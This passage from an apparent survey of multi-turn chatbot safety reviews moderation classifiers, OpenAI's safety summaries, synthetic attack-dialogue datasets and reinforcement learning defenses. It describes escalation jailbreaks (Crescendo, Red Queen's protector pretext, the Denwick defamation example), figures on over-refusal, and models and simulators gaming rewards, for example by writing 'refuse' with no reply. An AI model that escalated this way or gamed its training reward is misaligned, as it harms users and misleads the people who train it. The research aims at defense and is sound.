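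The researchers tested that network on 750 human-written attacks and 222 ordinary chats, each with three user messages. It scored 0.919, compared with 0.997 for Qwen3Guard, a small open classifier that reads the whole transcript, and 0.695 for Llama Guard 3. The attacks and the ordinary chats came from different collections, so a detector might score well partly by telling the collections apart. Still, on these short conversations the running signals were no more accurate than the best classifier that read the whole transcript.

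False alarms also depend on what a classifier counts as harmful. *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations* (2026) tested three moderation models on complete transcripts of 258 therapy conversations. OpenAI's model marked 2% as unsafe and Google's ShieldGemma 1%, but Meta's Llama Guard 3 marked 28%. About 90% of Llama Guard 3's alarms fell into its category for specialized advice, which includes medical advice. It was flagging therapists for offering guidance, a normal part of their job.

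The best evidence from a commercial service concerns the narrower danger of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's earlier classifiers for these weapons judged the user's input and the model's output separately, so attackers could disguise an answer to look harmless to anyone who hadn't read the question. Cunningham and colleagues replaced them with one classifier that reads the output in its conversational context.

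After this change, the system refused 0.038% of real traffic, down from 0.073%. Paid testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts against the old system and two in 226,000 against the new one. At the old rate, 226,000 attempts would have produced about four, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

The final version uses a probe that reads the protected model's activations and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. It costs 3.5% as much to run as the old system and refused 0.05% of real queries. Some of those refusals were presumably correct, so the false-alarm rate should be lower.

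An average error rate over all traffic can hide higher rates for some users. On chemistry questions, the classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), an earlier version of the system, blocked 3.4% of queries that Claude had been willing to answer, on top of the 3.6% that it refused by itself. A chemistry student may therefore get false alarms regularly even if most users never do.

### OpenAI's safety summaries

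OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes short, factual notes about earlier signs of danger, which ChatGPT can use in later chats. A model trained for safety reasoning writes the notes, which cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others. OpenAI says it keeps them for a limited time and that ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. Without such a note, ChatGPT could miss the danger in an ordinary-looking question from someone who had described a plan to hurt themselves or others in an earlier chat.

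OpenAI also updated ChatGPT's training and policies so that it would use context better within a single chat. It reported these gains in how often the model gave the intended safe response in difficult test conversations:

| Setting | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| One long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant | 39% | 52% |

OpenAI gave no starting rates and didn't say whether the gains are relative or in percentage points. A 50% gain could mean a rise from 40% to 60%, or from 60% to 90%. But since no rate can exceed 100%, the starting rate of suitable responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm was at most 67%. At least a third of those difficult cases therefore received an unsuitable response before the update.

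OpenAI also scored the notes in more than 4,000 evaluations, and they averaged 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The accuracy average doesn't show how serious the errors were, which matters a great deal to a person whose note is wrong. If the lowest possible score is 1, an average of 4.34 could mean that most notes had small flaws, or that one in six was completely wrong and the rest were perfect.

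In everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between responses with and without the summaries. This suggests that the summaries don't harm ordinary quality, but it doesn't show how often the system wrongly marks people as at risk. Because the summaries are rare, those errors would barely affect a comparison of everyday chats. OpenAI didn't publish the false-alarm rate, how often it creates a summary, how long it keeps one, or who scored the evaluations.

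### The privacy objection

Users can't opt out of this use of earlier chats. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* says that turning off memory or personalization does not disable it, and *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* gives the same warning for chats that stay out of the user's history. Users can review, correct and delete ordinary memories, but neither help page describes a way to do this with a safety summary.

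Someone who once wrote in despair may therefore find ChatGPT more cautious later without knowing why, and can't correct a note based on a misunderstanding. Users who know about the notes may also stop confiding in the chatbot, which would leave the system without the signals it needs.

The notes a chatbot saves automatically for ordinary memory can become quite personal. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash (2026) analyzed 2,050 memory entries from 80 ChatGPT users. ChatGPT had created 96% of them without the user asking. Just over half (52%) contained psychological insights about the user, and 28% contained personal data as European law defines it. Safety summaries have a much narrower purpose but cover a more sensitive subject.

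The best reason not to let users turn off the notes is that someone planning to hurt another person would do so, and a person in crisis might too. This justifies keeping the notes active, but not withholding the retention period or the error rate, since disclosing them wouldn't help anyone evade the system. Whether users should be able to correct a note is a harder question, because a person could deny a real risk, and bluntly telling someone that ChatGPT has flagged them as suicidal could do harm.

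*OpenAI Wants Enterprises to Trust Its Frontier Models With Sensitive Customer Data* (Willing, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI previewed a way to monitor for risky activity while discarding business customers' data immediately after processing. This could work well within one conversation, because the customer's software can resend the whole history with each request. But to connect one conversation with a later one, someone has to store at least a note about the first.

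## Training on example conversations

A developer can use a check that reads the whole chat to stop unsafe replies, but can also train the model to write better ones. This training uses example conversations that go wrong and shows the model where to change course. Several research groups have released such conversations since 2024. Training on them cuts attack success rates sharply when the test resembles the training data, but much less when the user escalates in some other way.

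### How researchers make the dialogues

Most of the dialogues are synthetic. Researchers start with a list of harmful requests and have one model play a user who works toward each request over several turns, while a second model answers. A judge model or a human reader then finds the turn where the second model should have responded differently, and another model writes a better reply for that turn. The researchers also mix in ordinary conversations, often two for every corrected one, so the trained model keeps answering harmless questions.

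In the conversation about Orla Denwick, the invented mayor whom a user wants to accuse of bribery without evidence, researchers could make the correction at turn 3 or turn 4.

| Turn | What the user asks for | Original reply | Corrected at turn 3 | Corrected at turn 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | How local newspapers cover bribery cases | Explains how reporters check a claim | Unchanged | Unchanged |
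| 2 | Which of those points the mayor's critics might raise | Lists several points | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| 3 | A short opinion column built from those points | Reports that critics suspect her of corruption | Notes that there is no evidence and offers a column asking the town to publish its contracts | Unchanged |
| 4 | The same column with fewer qualifications | States that she took bribes | The example ends at turn 3 | Declines, explains that the column already went too far and offers to rewrite it |

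Correcting turn 3 teaches the model not to write the column. But newspapers print columns about what critics suspect, so a model that learns to decline here may also refuse honest writers. Correcting turn 4 leaves the earlier column in the history, so the model practices recovering from its own concession. By then, though, the user already has a damaging column.

Researchers differ on which reply to correct. *LLMs know their vulnerabilities* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2024) corrects the first reply that a judge model scores as harmful. *X-Teaming* (Rahman, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the reply that fully grants the harmful request, so earlier replies that partly complied can stay in the conversation history.

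*MUSE* (2025) also corrects some earlier turns. Its simulated attacker tries many continuations of a conversation, and a turn counts as high-risk if the attempts that include it score badly enough on average. The model writes a safer version of its reply at that turn. This could catch a reply like the one at turn 2 in the Denwick example, which looks harmless but makes the later request easier.

### The datasets from 2024

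Ren and colleagues built SafeMTData from 600 harmful requests, using a simulated attacker that approached each request through related people, books or organizations. They mixed the resulting 1,680 training examples with twice as many ordinary chats. They then trained Meta's Llama 3 8B by supervised fine-tuning, teaching it to imitate the corrected replies.

| Training examples | Attack success | School mathematics | Coding | General knowledge |
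|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 77.9% | 58.5% | 66.5% |
| 500 | 34% | 75.5% | 55.5% | 66.8% |
| 1,680 | 32% | 73.3% | 52.4% | 66.9% |

The first 500 examples produced nearly all of the safety gain. The other 1,180 lowered attack success by only two more points, while mathematics scores fell by another 2.2 points and coding scores by another 3.1.

A second experiment gives better evidence that the dialogues themselves matter. Ren and colleagues tested a defense that disrupts activations resembling harmful ones. Attacks succeeded 28.0% of the time when they trained it on single messages and 16.5% when they trained it on their dialogues.

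*Red Queen* (Jiang, Aggarwal et al., 2024) studies attacks in which a user hides a harmful aim by posing as a protector. The user claims that someone else is planning a crime and asks what the plan might look like, supposedly to compare it with the real one. Llama 3.1 70B wrote 40 such scenarios, which the researchers combined with 14 categories of harm. They took 20 successful attacks from each combination, 11,200 in all, and had Llama 3.1 405B write a safe reply to each.

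Training on these replies lowered the attack success rate from 19.8% to 1.2% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 50.2% to 0.1% for the 405B model. Scores on a difficult knowledge and reasoning test barely changed. But the 5,539 test conversations came from the same collection as the training examples, so the models mostly faced familiar scenarios involving different crimes.

Jiang and colleagues found that adding 11,500 comparisons from HH-RLHF to the preference data raised attack success against the 70B model from 1.3% to 26.0%. They suggest that HH-RLHF reflects the varying intuitions of individual workers and conflicts with the new examples. HH-RLHF also lacks good recoveries, which could have weakened the effect of the new examples.

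### Larger and more varied collections

Rahman and colleagues' XGuard-Train is a dataset of 30,695 conversations averaging 5.1 turns. A planning model wrote two to five approaches to each of 10,000 harmful requests, with different personas and settings. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3 played the assistant. A model wrote replacement replies, which had to explain the problem, refuse and fit the flow of the conversation.

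The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 14,000 of these conversations plus ordinary data. Their own attack method succeeded 22.6% of the time against this version, 49.1% against one trained on SafeMTData and 80.5% against one trained only on ordinary data. In their results table, the rates are much higher for the version trained on their conversations (52.2%) and the SafeMTData version (93.7%), but there the attacker had up to 50 plans and ten turns per request. These higher limits probably explain the difference. If so, a persistent attacker still succeeded about half the time against the most resistant of the three versions.

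The side effects varied with the model and the training data. On school mathematics, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B scored 70% after ordinary training, 63% with XGuard-Train and 33% with SafeMTData. Training on conversations also doesn't guarantee better refusals of single-message attacks. On one set of these attacks, XGuard-Train raised the rate of harmful answers from 10% to 18% for Llama but lowered it from 8.75% to 5.5% for Qwen.

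*SafeTy Reasoning Elicitation Alignment for Multi-Turn Dialogues* (Kuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained a small, separate model to warn the assistant and left the assistant itself unchanged. People labeled every turn of 2,177 dialogues for malicious intent, using 37 categories and a severity score from 0 to 10. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote reasoning to support each label, and the small model learned to produce both the reasoning and a warning. During a conversation, the small model reads the dialogue and attaches its warning to the user's latest message, and the assistant decides how to respond.

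With the warnings, average attack success against GPT-4.1 fell from 83.3% to 40.7% over three attack methods. Warnings from the same small model without this training lowered it only to 79.3%, so training on the dialogues accounts for most of the drop. The score on a test of general knowledge also fell, from 91.3% to 87.2%, perhaps because the small model sometimes attached warnings to ordinary exam questions. The labelers knew the attacker's goal from the start, which made it much easier for them to label an innocent-looking second turn as malicious than it would be for a model reading the conversation as it happens.

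### A successor from 2026

Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026) combined several of these ideas in a defense called *TRACE*. They used five attack methods to generate its 4,000 hostile conversations, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 labeled every turn. They also added 2,400 ordinary conversations and 600 that move step by step toward a question that sounds dangerous but is harmless.

Before each reply, the trained model writes a short assessment. It lists signs of manipulation, makes the best case that the user is harmless and the best case that they are not, and scores the risk from 1 to 5. It answers normally at 1 or 2, answers with limits at 3, and declines at 4 or 5. The assessment adds about 250 tokens per turn in harmless chats.

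Miah and colleagues compared defenses for Llama 3.1 8B by using seven attack methods on 120 harmful requests they had kept out of training. They also measured how often each version of the model fully answered harmless prompts that sound harmful.

| Version | Average attack success | Most successful attack | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added defense | 74.9% | 98.3% | 93.0% |
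| Trained on XGuard-Train | 44.4% | 79.2% | 87.5% |
| Trained on the Red Queen data | 37.5% | 80.0% | 78.8% |
| *TRACE*, imitation only | 29.0% | 40.8% | 90.1% |
| *TRACE*, with reinforcement learning | 14.5% | 21.7% | 93.3% |

The test favors *TRACE* because five of the seven attack methods were also used to generate its training conversations, while each of the older datasets came from one method. Still, training on *TRACE* improved safety without making the model refuse harmless prompts more often, which was not true of either older dataset. The same training method lowered average attack success for Qwen3-8B from 77.0% to 13.8%.

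Similar datasets exist for models that read images. Hu and colleagues expanded single messages into dialogues of one to ten turns, and the model they trained offers a safer alternative when it refuses. *Towards Multi-modal Multi-turn Safety* (2026) describes 11,270 synthetic dialogues with several images each, plus 500 separate refusal examples. At least 300 of those refusals open with "I'm sorry". This teaches a recognizable way to refuse but could also encourage stock apologies.

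### Imitation and pairs with a shared history

Supervised fine-tuning shows the model only the better reply, while preference training uses a better and a worse reply to the same conversation. Jiang and colleagues used a common form called direct preference optimization, which minimizes

$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{P_M(r^+ \mid H,q)}{P_0(r^+ \mid H,q)} - \beta \log\frac{P_M(r^- \mid H,q)}{P_0(r^- \mid H,q)}\right)\right]$$

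Here $H$ is the shared history, $q$ the latest user message, $r^+$ the better reply and $r^-$ the worse one. $P_M$ is the probability under the model in training and $P_0$ the probability under the model before training. The factor $\beta$ scales the difference, and the function $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1.

In the Denwick example corrected at turn 4, $H$ is the first three turns and $q$ is the request for fewer qualifications. The better reply declines and the worse one accuses the mayor. With $\beta = 1$, the loss starts at 0.69. If training doubles the probability of declining and halves that of accusing her, the loss falls to 0.22.

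Training on a pair of good and bad replies makes the good reply more likely and the bad one less likely. Pairs take more work to produce than good replies alone, because every conversation history also needs a realistic bad reply. SafeMTData contains only refusals, so *X-Boundary* (2025) obtained harmful replies by sending the same user messages to a DeepSeek model and keeping the replies that a classifier marked as harmful.

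It's hard to say which method works better. In Miah and colleagues' comparison, the Red Queen version, trained on pairs, resisted attacks better than the XGuard-Train version, trained by imitation, but it refused more harmless prompts. The two versions learned from different dialogues, so the training method may not explain these differences.

### Why the pairs still carry a turn-level signal

Even when a pair includes a long conversation history, its label applies to only one reply. A rater at turn 2 of the Denwick conversation may prefer a longer list of points for the mayor's critics, and the label does not record that the longer list made the accusation at turn 4 easier to write.

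*MUSE* comes closest to solving this because it uses what happens later in a conversation to decide which turns to correct, but it still trains on one reply at a time. Methods such as *MTSA* (2025) change the training signal by using reinforcement learning over several turns.

The history in each pair is fixed, as in a replay test, and in most datasets another model wrote it. Two models with the same training loss can therefore behave differently in a real chat, just as they can after training on single messages. In an unrelated 2026 paper also called *TRACE*, Fengpeng Li and colleagues prove that this holds for any training on a limited set of contexts, so adding more pairs can reduce the problem but can't rule it out.

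Li and colleagues also got better results from single-message pairs than earlier methods had, by giving more weight to the parts of each reply that matter most for refusing. Across five open models and seven multi-turn attacks, attacks succeeded 29.0% of the time on average, compared with 52.8% for earlier methods. Models may therefore be able to learn some of what example dialogues teach without training on them.

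### What the laboratories disclose

Meta's multi-turn preference data for Llama 3 provides the same reply-by-reply signal. OpenAI has disclosed more about its aims than its data. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes working with more than 170 mental health experts to help ChatGPT recognize distress, respond with care and guide people toward support. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* attributes the company's progress in spotting risk over long chats to years of training, evaluation and red-teaming. Neither document gives enough detail for outsiders to repeat the method or test it against the public datasets.

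### New styles of escalation

The variety of synthetic dialogues depends on the method used to generate them. Rahman and colleagues measured how much the attack plans for the same request differed from each other. The method behind SafeMTData scored 0.278 and their own method scored 0.702, where higher means more varied.

A model trained on narrow data can learn to recognize only one kind of attack. After Llama 3 8B was trained on SafeMTData, the attack method used to build that dataset succeeded against it 21.4% of the time, and Crescendo succeeded 12.0% of the time. Rahman and colleagues' method succeeded 91.8% of the time, slightly more often than against the original model (85.5%). Training on the Red Queen data had cut the success rate of the Red Queen attack to about 1%, but one of Miah and colleagues' seven attacks still succeeded 80.0% of the time, compared with 86.7% with no defense.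 Kuo and colleagues' warnings lowered the success rate of Crescendo against GPT-4.1 from 88% to 18%, but lowered that of Rahman and colleagues' method only from 100% to 90%.

Training on a variety of attack methods helps a model resist new ones. Miah and colleagues' final model cut the success of the five methods in its training data by about 84% on average, and the success of two methods it had not been trained on by about 70%. This drop in protection is much smaller than with the older datasets. However, the two new methods also used language models to automate the attacks, and skilled people might find approaches that none of these programs would.

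The attack-based datasets provide little information about safety drift. Their simulated users have a harmful goal from the start, so a model trained on them learns to notice manipulation, which is absent when a sleepless user believes they are invincible.

### Learning to distrust long chats

If every escalating conversation in the training data ends in a refusal, the model can lower its loss by learning a crude rule, such as refusing after several turns on a sensitive subject. Using preference pairs in which both replies follow the same conversation doesn't prevent this, because the refusal is always the preferred reply in pairs that come from attacks. The training data also needs to include long conversations in which the helpful reply is the right one.

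Training a model to refuse harmful requests can also make it refuse normal ones. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) tracked a small Qwen model as it learned to refuse harmful single messages. During the early and middle stages of training, its chance of refusing a normal request reached about 10%. This happened because the normal prompts resembled harmful ones, and two long conversations on related subjects may resemble each other even more than two short questions do.

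Ordinary chats in the training mix offer only partial protection, since a long chat about holiday plans is easy to tell apart from an attack. Miah and colleagues' 600 sensitive but harmless conversations protect better because they develop the way an escalating attack does. Their model flagged signs of manipulation in 4% of attack conversations at turn 1 and 85% at turn 7, while the rate in harmless conversations stayed near zero throughout.

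But the harmless prompts in the over-refusal test were all single messages. A model could pass this test and still refuse to answer a nurse who has spent twenty turns asking about overdoses. A better test would ask the same harmless question at the start of a conversation and after a long, innocent discussion of a sensitive topic, then compare how often the model answers.

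## Rewarding whole conversations

A preference pair can improve a model's fourth reply, but it can't teach the model that its second reply made the fourth request easier to grant. The model can learn this only if the training signal depends on what happens after each reply, so it must take part in complete conversations during training. Researchers do this with reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for replies it writes itself.

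### A score for the reply or for the conversation

With a turn-level signal, training maximizes

$$J_{\text{turn}} = \mathbb{E}_{(H,q)\sim D}\big[\rho(H, q, r)\big]$$

where $H$ is a history from a fixed dataset $D$, $q$ is the latest user message, $r$ is the model's reply and $\rho$ is the reward for that reply. The judge may read the whole history before setting $\rho$, but the reward ignores whatever the user does next.

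With a conversation-level signal, training maximizes the return, a total over the whole conversation:

$$J_{\text{conv}} = \mathbb{E}_{M,U}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{\,t-1}\rho_t + \gamma^{\,T-1}R(H_T)\Big]$$

The model $M$ and the user $U$ write the conversation together. The reward for the reply at turn $t$ is $\rho_t$, and $R(H_T)$ is one score for the finished transcript. The discount $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later turns count for less. Some methods use only the turn rewards, and others use only the final score.

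Suppose two judges score the conversation about Mayor Denwick. The first reads one exchange at a time and scores each reply from 0 to 1. The second reads the finished transcript, sees that the assistant has written an unsupported accusation of bribery, and gives the conversation $-4$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the return from each turn onwards is as follows.

| Turn | Reply | Score alone | Return from this turn on |
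|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Explains how reporters check a claim | 0.9 | 0.03 |
| 2 | Lists points the mayor's critics might raise | 0.9 | -0.97 |
| 3 | Writes a column reporting the critics' suspicions | 0.8 | -2.08 |
| 4 | Removes the qualifications | 0.8 | -3.20 |

The replies average 0.85 when the first judge scores them separately. But the second reply's return is $0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.81 \times (0.8 - 4) = -0.97$. Suppose the model had instead said there was no evidence against the mayor and described how towns audit their contracts. The first judge might give that reply only 0.7, because it answers the question less directly. If the next two replies also scored 0.7 and the second judge found nothing wrong with the transcript (a score of 0), the return would be 1.90. Conversation-level training therefore favors the more cautious reply, even though turn-level training would favor the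 list.

That preference depends on who is asking. An honest user might take the list and write a fair column, for a return of 2.27. The list is the better reply if fewer than about 11% of such conversations end in the accusation. The developer sets that percentage during training by choosing the simulated users.

### Which turn gets the blame

Credit assignment means working out how much each reply contributed to a bad ending. Discounting is a crude way to do this because it assigns blame only by distance from the end. In the example, it cuts the value of the first reply from 0.9 to 0.03, even though there was nothing wrong with explaining how reporters check claims.

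*Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) compares two continuations instead. The model returns to one turn, writes two different replies and finishes the conversation from each. Everything before that turn is the same in both versions, so on average the difference between the two final scores equals the difference in value between the two replies. In the Denwick example, the cautious reply at turn 2 comes out ahead by 2.87. A single comparison is unreliable because the user may react differently by chance, but the errors average out over many comparisons.

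Gao and colleagues aimed to improve ordinary conversation, not safety. They used the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 as the simulated user, and the 8-billion-parameter model they trained outperformed the larger model in long dialogues.

Assigning credit to individual turns is harder in safety than in many other tasks. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) notes that existing methods usually rely on a known correct answer or measurable progress towards a goal. A conversation that is becoming dangerous has neither, so someone has to judge how much each turn contributed.

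One alternative is to give extra weight to turns where the model is inconsistent. The researchers behind *Towards Multi-modal Multi-turn Safety* have a model answer each message eight times, and a judge scores every answer for safety. The weight of a turn depends on

$$U_t = \text{Var}_t \cdot e^{-\bar s_t}$$

where $\text{Var}_t$ is the variance of the eight safety scores and $\bar s_t$ is their average. Turns where the model sometimes refuses and sometimes complies get the most weight. The paper argues that the formula also penalizes turns where the model is always unsafe, but if all eight scores are equally bad, the variance is zero and so is $U_t$. Such a turn gets the same minimal weight as one where the model is always safe.

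The same idea works within a single reply. In "I cannot help", "cannot" is the clearest sign of refusal, but "I" leads to it. *TRACE*, the paper by Fengpeng Li and colleagues on single-message training, gives each word credit for the refusal evidence that follows it. If "I" scores 0.2 and "cannot" scores 0.5, then with a discount of 0.9 the value of "I" rises to $0.2 + 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.65$.

### The training loop

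Most of these methods follow a similar cycle:

1. The developer chooses a starting point, such as a harmful request or an ordinary question, and gives it to a simulated user.
2. The simulated user and the model take turns until the conversation ends or reaches a limit, often five to ten turns.
3. They repeat the conversation several times from the same starting point, which gives a group of different transcripts.
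4. A judge reads the transcripts and scores each turn, each whole conversation or both.
5. The training algorithm makes the replies in the better conversations more likely and those in the worse ones less likely. A penalty stops the model from moving too far from its earlier version.
6. The updated model starts a new round.

A common algorithm for the fifth step is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each conversation's score with its group's average. If three conversations score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, their advantages are 0.3, 0 and -0.3. *MIMESIS* (2026), a study of simulated users as training environments, uses GRPO with a simulator that stays fixed while the assistant learns. The simulated user's words are part of the assistant's input but not its loss, so the assistant doesn't learn to imitate the user.

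Unlike in most example dialogues, the model reads its own earlier replies in this loop and learns from its own concessions.

### MTSA and future rewards

*MTSA* (Guo and colleagues, 2025) applies Gao and colleagues' method to safety, with a model that learns to attack as its simulated user. For two replies $r$ and $r'$ to the same history, the loss is

$$L = \left(\frac{1}{\eta}\left[\log\frac{P_M(r)}{P_0(r)} - \log\frac{P_M(r')}{P_0(r')}\right] - \big[R(H_T) - R(H'_T)\big]\right)^2$$

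$P_M$ is the probability under the model being trained, $P_0$ is the probability before the current round, and $\eta$ sets the size of the change. $H_T$ and $H'_T$ are the transcripts that follow from the two replies. If $H_T$ scores 1, $H'_T$ scores 0, and $\eta = 1$, the loss reaches zero when the odds of choosing $r$ over $r'$ have risen by a factor of about 2.7. The score covers both harm and helpfulness.

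Guo and colleagues trained the attacker from Zephyr-7B and used it against two small open models, Zephyr-7B itself and Llama 2 7B. In each of three rounds, they sampled 600 harmful aims and 1,000 harmless prompts. Conversations had at most five turns. At first, the researchers used a safety prompt to rewrite the harmful replies, and paired each reply with its better alternative. In later rounds, they took the pairs from the models' own varied replies. The attacker and the defender both learned from the results.

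| Test | Zephyr-7B before | Zephyr-7B after | Llama 2 7B before | Llama 2 7B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success of MTSA's trained attacker | 74.5% | 23.5% | 50.5% | 24.0% |
| Harmful replies in CoSafe dialogues | 41.2% | 18.8% | 39.4% | 15.4% |
| Harmful replies to single BeaverTails prompts | 24.5% | 11.5% | 21.5% | 10.4% |
| Conversation quality (MT-Bench score) | 6.76 | 6.78 | 5.64 | 5.57 |
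| Harmless prompts refused (XSTest) | 28.3% | 23.1% | 34.0% | 25.2% |

The gains also carried over to attacks from other research groups. The Red Queen attack's success rate against Zephyr-7B fell from 57.5% to 19.5%, and the rate for the method behind SafeMTData fell from 43.5% to 12.5%. The effect on over-refusal is less clear, because the results table shows fewer refusals of harmless prompts but the paper elsewhere reports a 5.62% rise in the over-refusal rate.

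### The last reply or every reply

Guo and colleagues argue that training only on the last reply makes safety generalize poorly, because harm builds up over the conversation. By contrast, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *ShallowDefend* that early turns are mostly easy, so spreading the reward over every turn could teach a model to defend itself only on the easy ones. Their method lets the model write every reply but updates it only on the last one.

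Before each reply, the model writes a line about the user's intent and a decision to comply or refuse. In one version of the method, a judge model scores the final reply. In another, a simple rule checks whether the final decision was to refuse in conversations built from harmful requests and to comply in ordinary ones. Half of the training conversations are harmless but resemble the harmful ones in form and length, so the model can't simply learn to distrust long chats.

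Ma and colleagues also used the same data to train models with MTSA's objective and with ordinary preference pairs. The safety figures below are averages over five sets of test conversations.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B: safe | Llama 3.1 8B: harmless prompts refused | Qwen3-8B: safe | Qwen3-8B: harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 59.9% | 10.0% | 46.1% | 7.2% |
| Preference pairs | 69.4% | 10.4% | 80.2% | 26.0% |
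| MTSA's objective | 69.2% | 10.8% | 84.8% | 38.4% |
| Last reply, judge's score | 92.9% | 21.6% | 87.6% | 16.8% |
| Last reply, rule | 90.4% | 20.4% | 93.4% | 26.4% |

On Llama, counting future turns did no better than ordinary preference pairs. On Qwen, it made the model 4.6 points safer, but the model also refused many more harmless prompts. These results are evidence against MTSA's objective but not necessarily against the whole method, because the comparison used attack scripts written in advance, while MTSA's attacker adapts to the defender. Ma and colleagues were also testing a rival to their own method, and they had to change one setting before MTSA's objective had any effect on Qwen.

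When Ma and colleagues spread their own reward over every turn, the model became less safe and refused fewer harmless prompts. This result supports their argument about easy turns, but only for their type of reward, which does not measure how an early reply affects later ones.

If training updates only the last reply, the model in the Denwick conversation could learn to decline at turn 4 and still write the damaging column at turn 3, because no update would directly discourage writing it. The final turn would also get a perfect score. Final-reply training therefore works much better for dangers where only the last step matters than for conversations where each reply can do harm, including those with distressed users.

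### Users that adapt during training

Hu and colleagues' SaFeR-Steer method uses a "tutor" model that scores each reply and then writes the next user message in response to it. The reward for a conversation is

$$R = \lambda \min_t \rho_t + (1-\lambda)\,\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\rho_t$$

so one bad reply can't disappear into a good average. If the tutor reads the history and gives the last Denwick reply 0 instead of 0.8, the average only falls from 0.85 to 0.65, but the minimum falls to 0. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the reward is about 0.33. All four replies then share the low score, however, including the harmless first one.

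Hu and colleagues report large gains in safety and helpfulness. The 7B model handled 64.9% of test conversations safely, up from 24.7%, and 72.4% helpfully, up from 46.5%. On SafeMT, a test from another group, the 3B model's safety score rose from 42.3 to 67.0 and its helpfulness score from 18.5 to 43.9.

Most of the improvement came from the example dialogues the model was trained on before reinforcement learning. Without them, the 3B model's safety rate in conversations fell by 31.1 points, while removing either the special reward or the adaptive user lowered it by about 4.5 points. After reinforcement learning on single messages, the model was safe in 17.1% of conversations, compared with 21.8% after imitation alone.

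Self-play trains the attacker as well as the defender. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) found that training against an evolving attacker improved the defender's safety by 17.33% over training against a fixed one, and also led to better answers to ordinary requests.

Each extra round of training seems to help less. In *CHASE* (2026), three rounds reduced the average harmfulness score of replies to five unfamiliar attacks from about 0.48 to 0.27, then 0.16 and 0.12. The hardest attack to defend against was one that adapts to the replies it receives. The trained attacker succeeded more often, but its successes became less convincing, with their score falling from 4.79 to 2.38 out of 5. A developer who looked only at the attacker's success rate would have thought the defense was getting worse.

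### Keeping a conversation out of dangerous states

Rewards average over many conversations, so a model can score well and still fail badly in a few. Another approach is to forbid certain states. Hu, Robey and Liu (2025), in *Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness against Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attacks*, borrow the idea from control theory, which engineers use to keep machines such as robots within safe limits. Their system reduces the conversation to a list of numbers $z$ and updates it every turn. A small network then estimates a danger score $h(z, q)$ for the next message $q$: the probability that the reply will be unsafe minus that of the likeliest safe rating. The state counts as safe if

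$$\max_{q \in Q} h(z, q) < 0$$

where $Q$ is the set of messages that could plausibly come next. A return averages over the users in training, whereas this condition depends on the worst plausible next message. By this standard, the column about the mayor's critics could be unsafe even before anyone asks for the accusation, because a single edit would produce it.

Nobody can list every plausible message, so during training the researchers assume that the attacker's actual message is the worst one. Once deployed, the system scores only the message that arrives and blocks it if the danger is too high. It leaves the assistant unchanged, so it also works with commercial models.

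| Model | Crescendo success | Conversation quality (out of 10) | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.5% → 26.0% | 9.35 → 8.77 | 0.4% → 2.6% |
| o1 | 44.5% → 28.0% | 9.22 → 8.83 | 3.9% → 5.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.5% → 12.0% | 9.14 → 8.61 | 5.2% → 7.4% |

Miah and colleagues' *TRACE*, which used this system for comparison, reports that the system's released version was trained on four attack methods. These include Crescendo and the other two methods in Hu, Robey and Liu's main test. The results therefore show that the system transfers from one assistant to another, but they provide little evidence about how it handles unfamiliar ways of escalating.

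### How the training can go wrong

**Refusing early.** If the reward measured only safety, a model that declined all four messages about the mayor would get a perfect score. Researchers usually prevent this by adding a helpfulness score or harmless conversations, but models find other shortcuts. Ma and colleagues note that under their rule alone, a model could earn full reward by writing "refuse" and then no reply, so they required a reply. When they limited the length of the whole conversation, their model learned to write very long answers to the easy early questions, which used up the space for the difficult later ones. They fixed this by limiting each reply to 2,048 tokens. All their trained models still refused more harmless prompts than the original models did.

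The opposite happened in the experiments for *Towards Multi-modal Multi-turn Safety*, where models trained only with reinforcement learning tended to answer even after recognizing a harmful aim. The researchers then added a step before reinforcement learning that used about 500 examples to teach the models to refuse. The full method cut the success rate of attacks on a 7B model from 48.9% to 28.1% in eight-turn dialogues. A second model refused 12.8% of harmless prompts, down from 17.0%.

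*GPT-Red* (2026), a paper on automated attacks, found that attackers trained against a single defender did worse against others, so the researchers trained several defenders at once. A defender can overfit in the same way by learning the habits of its simulated user.

Simulated users also have limits. MTSA's attacker was most effective at its third turn and grew steadily weaker after that, so longer conversations with it would offer little useful practice. Simulators trained with rewards can also exploit the reward. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) describes how a simulator rewarded for covering its task can put everything into the first message, which removes the gradual disclosure that makes a conversation hard. The paper counters this by rewarding natural behavior as well.

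Most of these simulated users are attackers, so they are no more useful against drift than the attack dialogues. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that rewarding simulated people for staying consistent significantly reduced contradictions over a conversation. Such simulators could help with training against drift, but they would need to change during a conversation the way a distressed person does, and a reward for consistency might discourage that.

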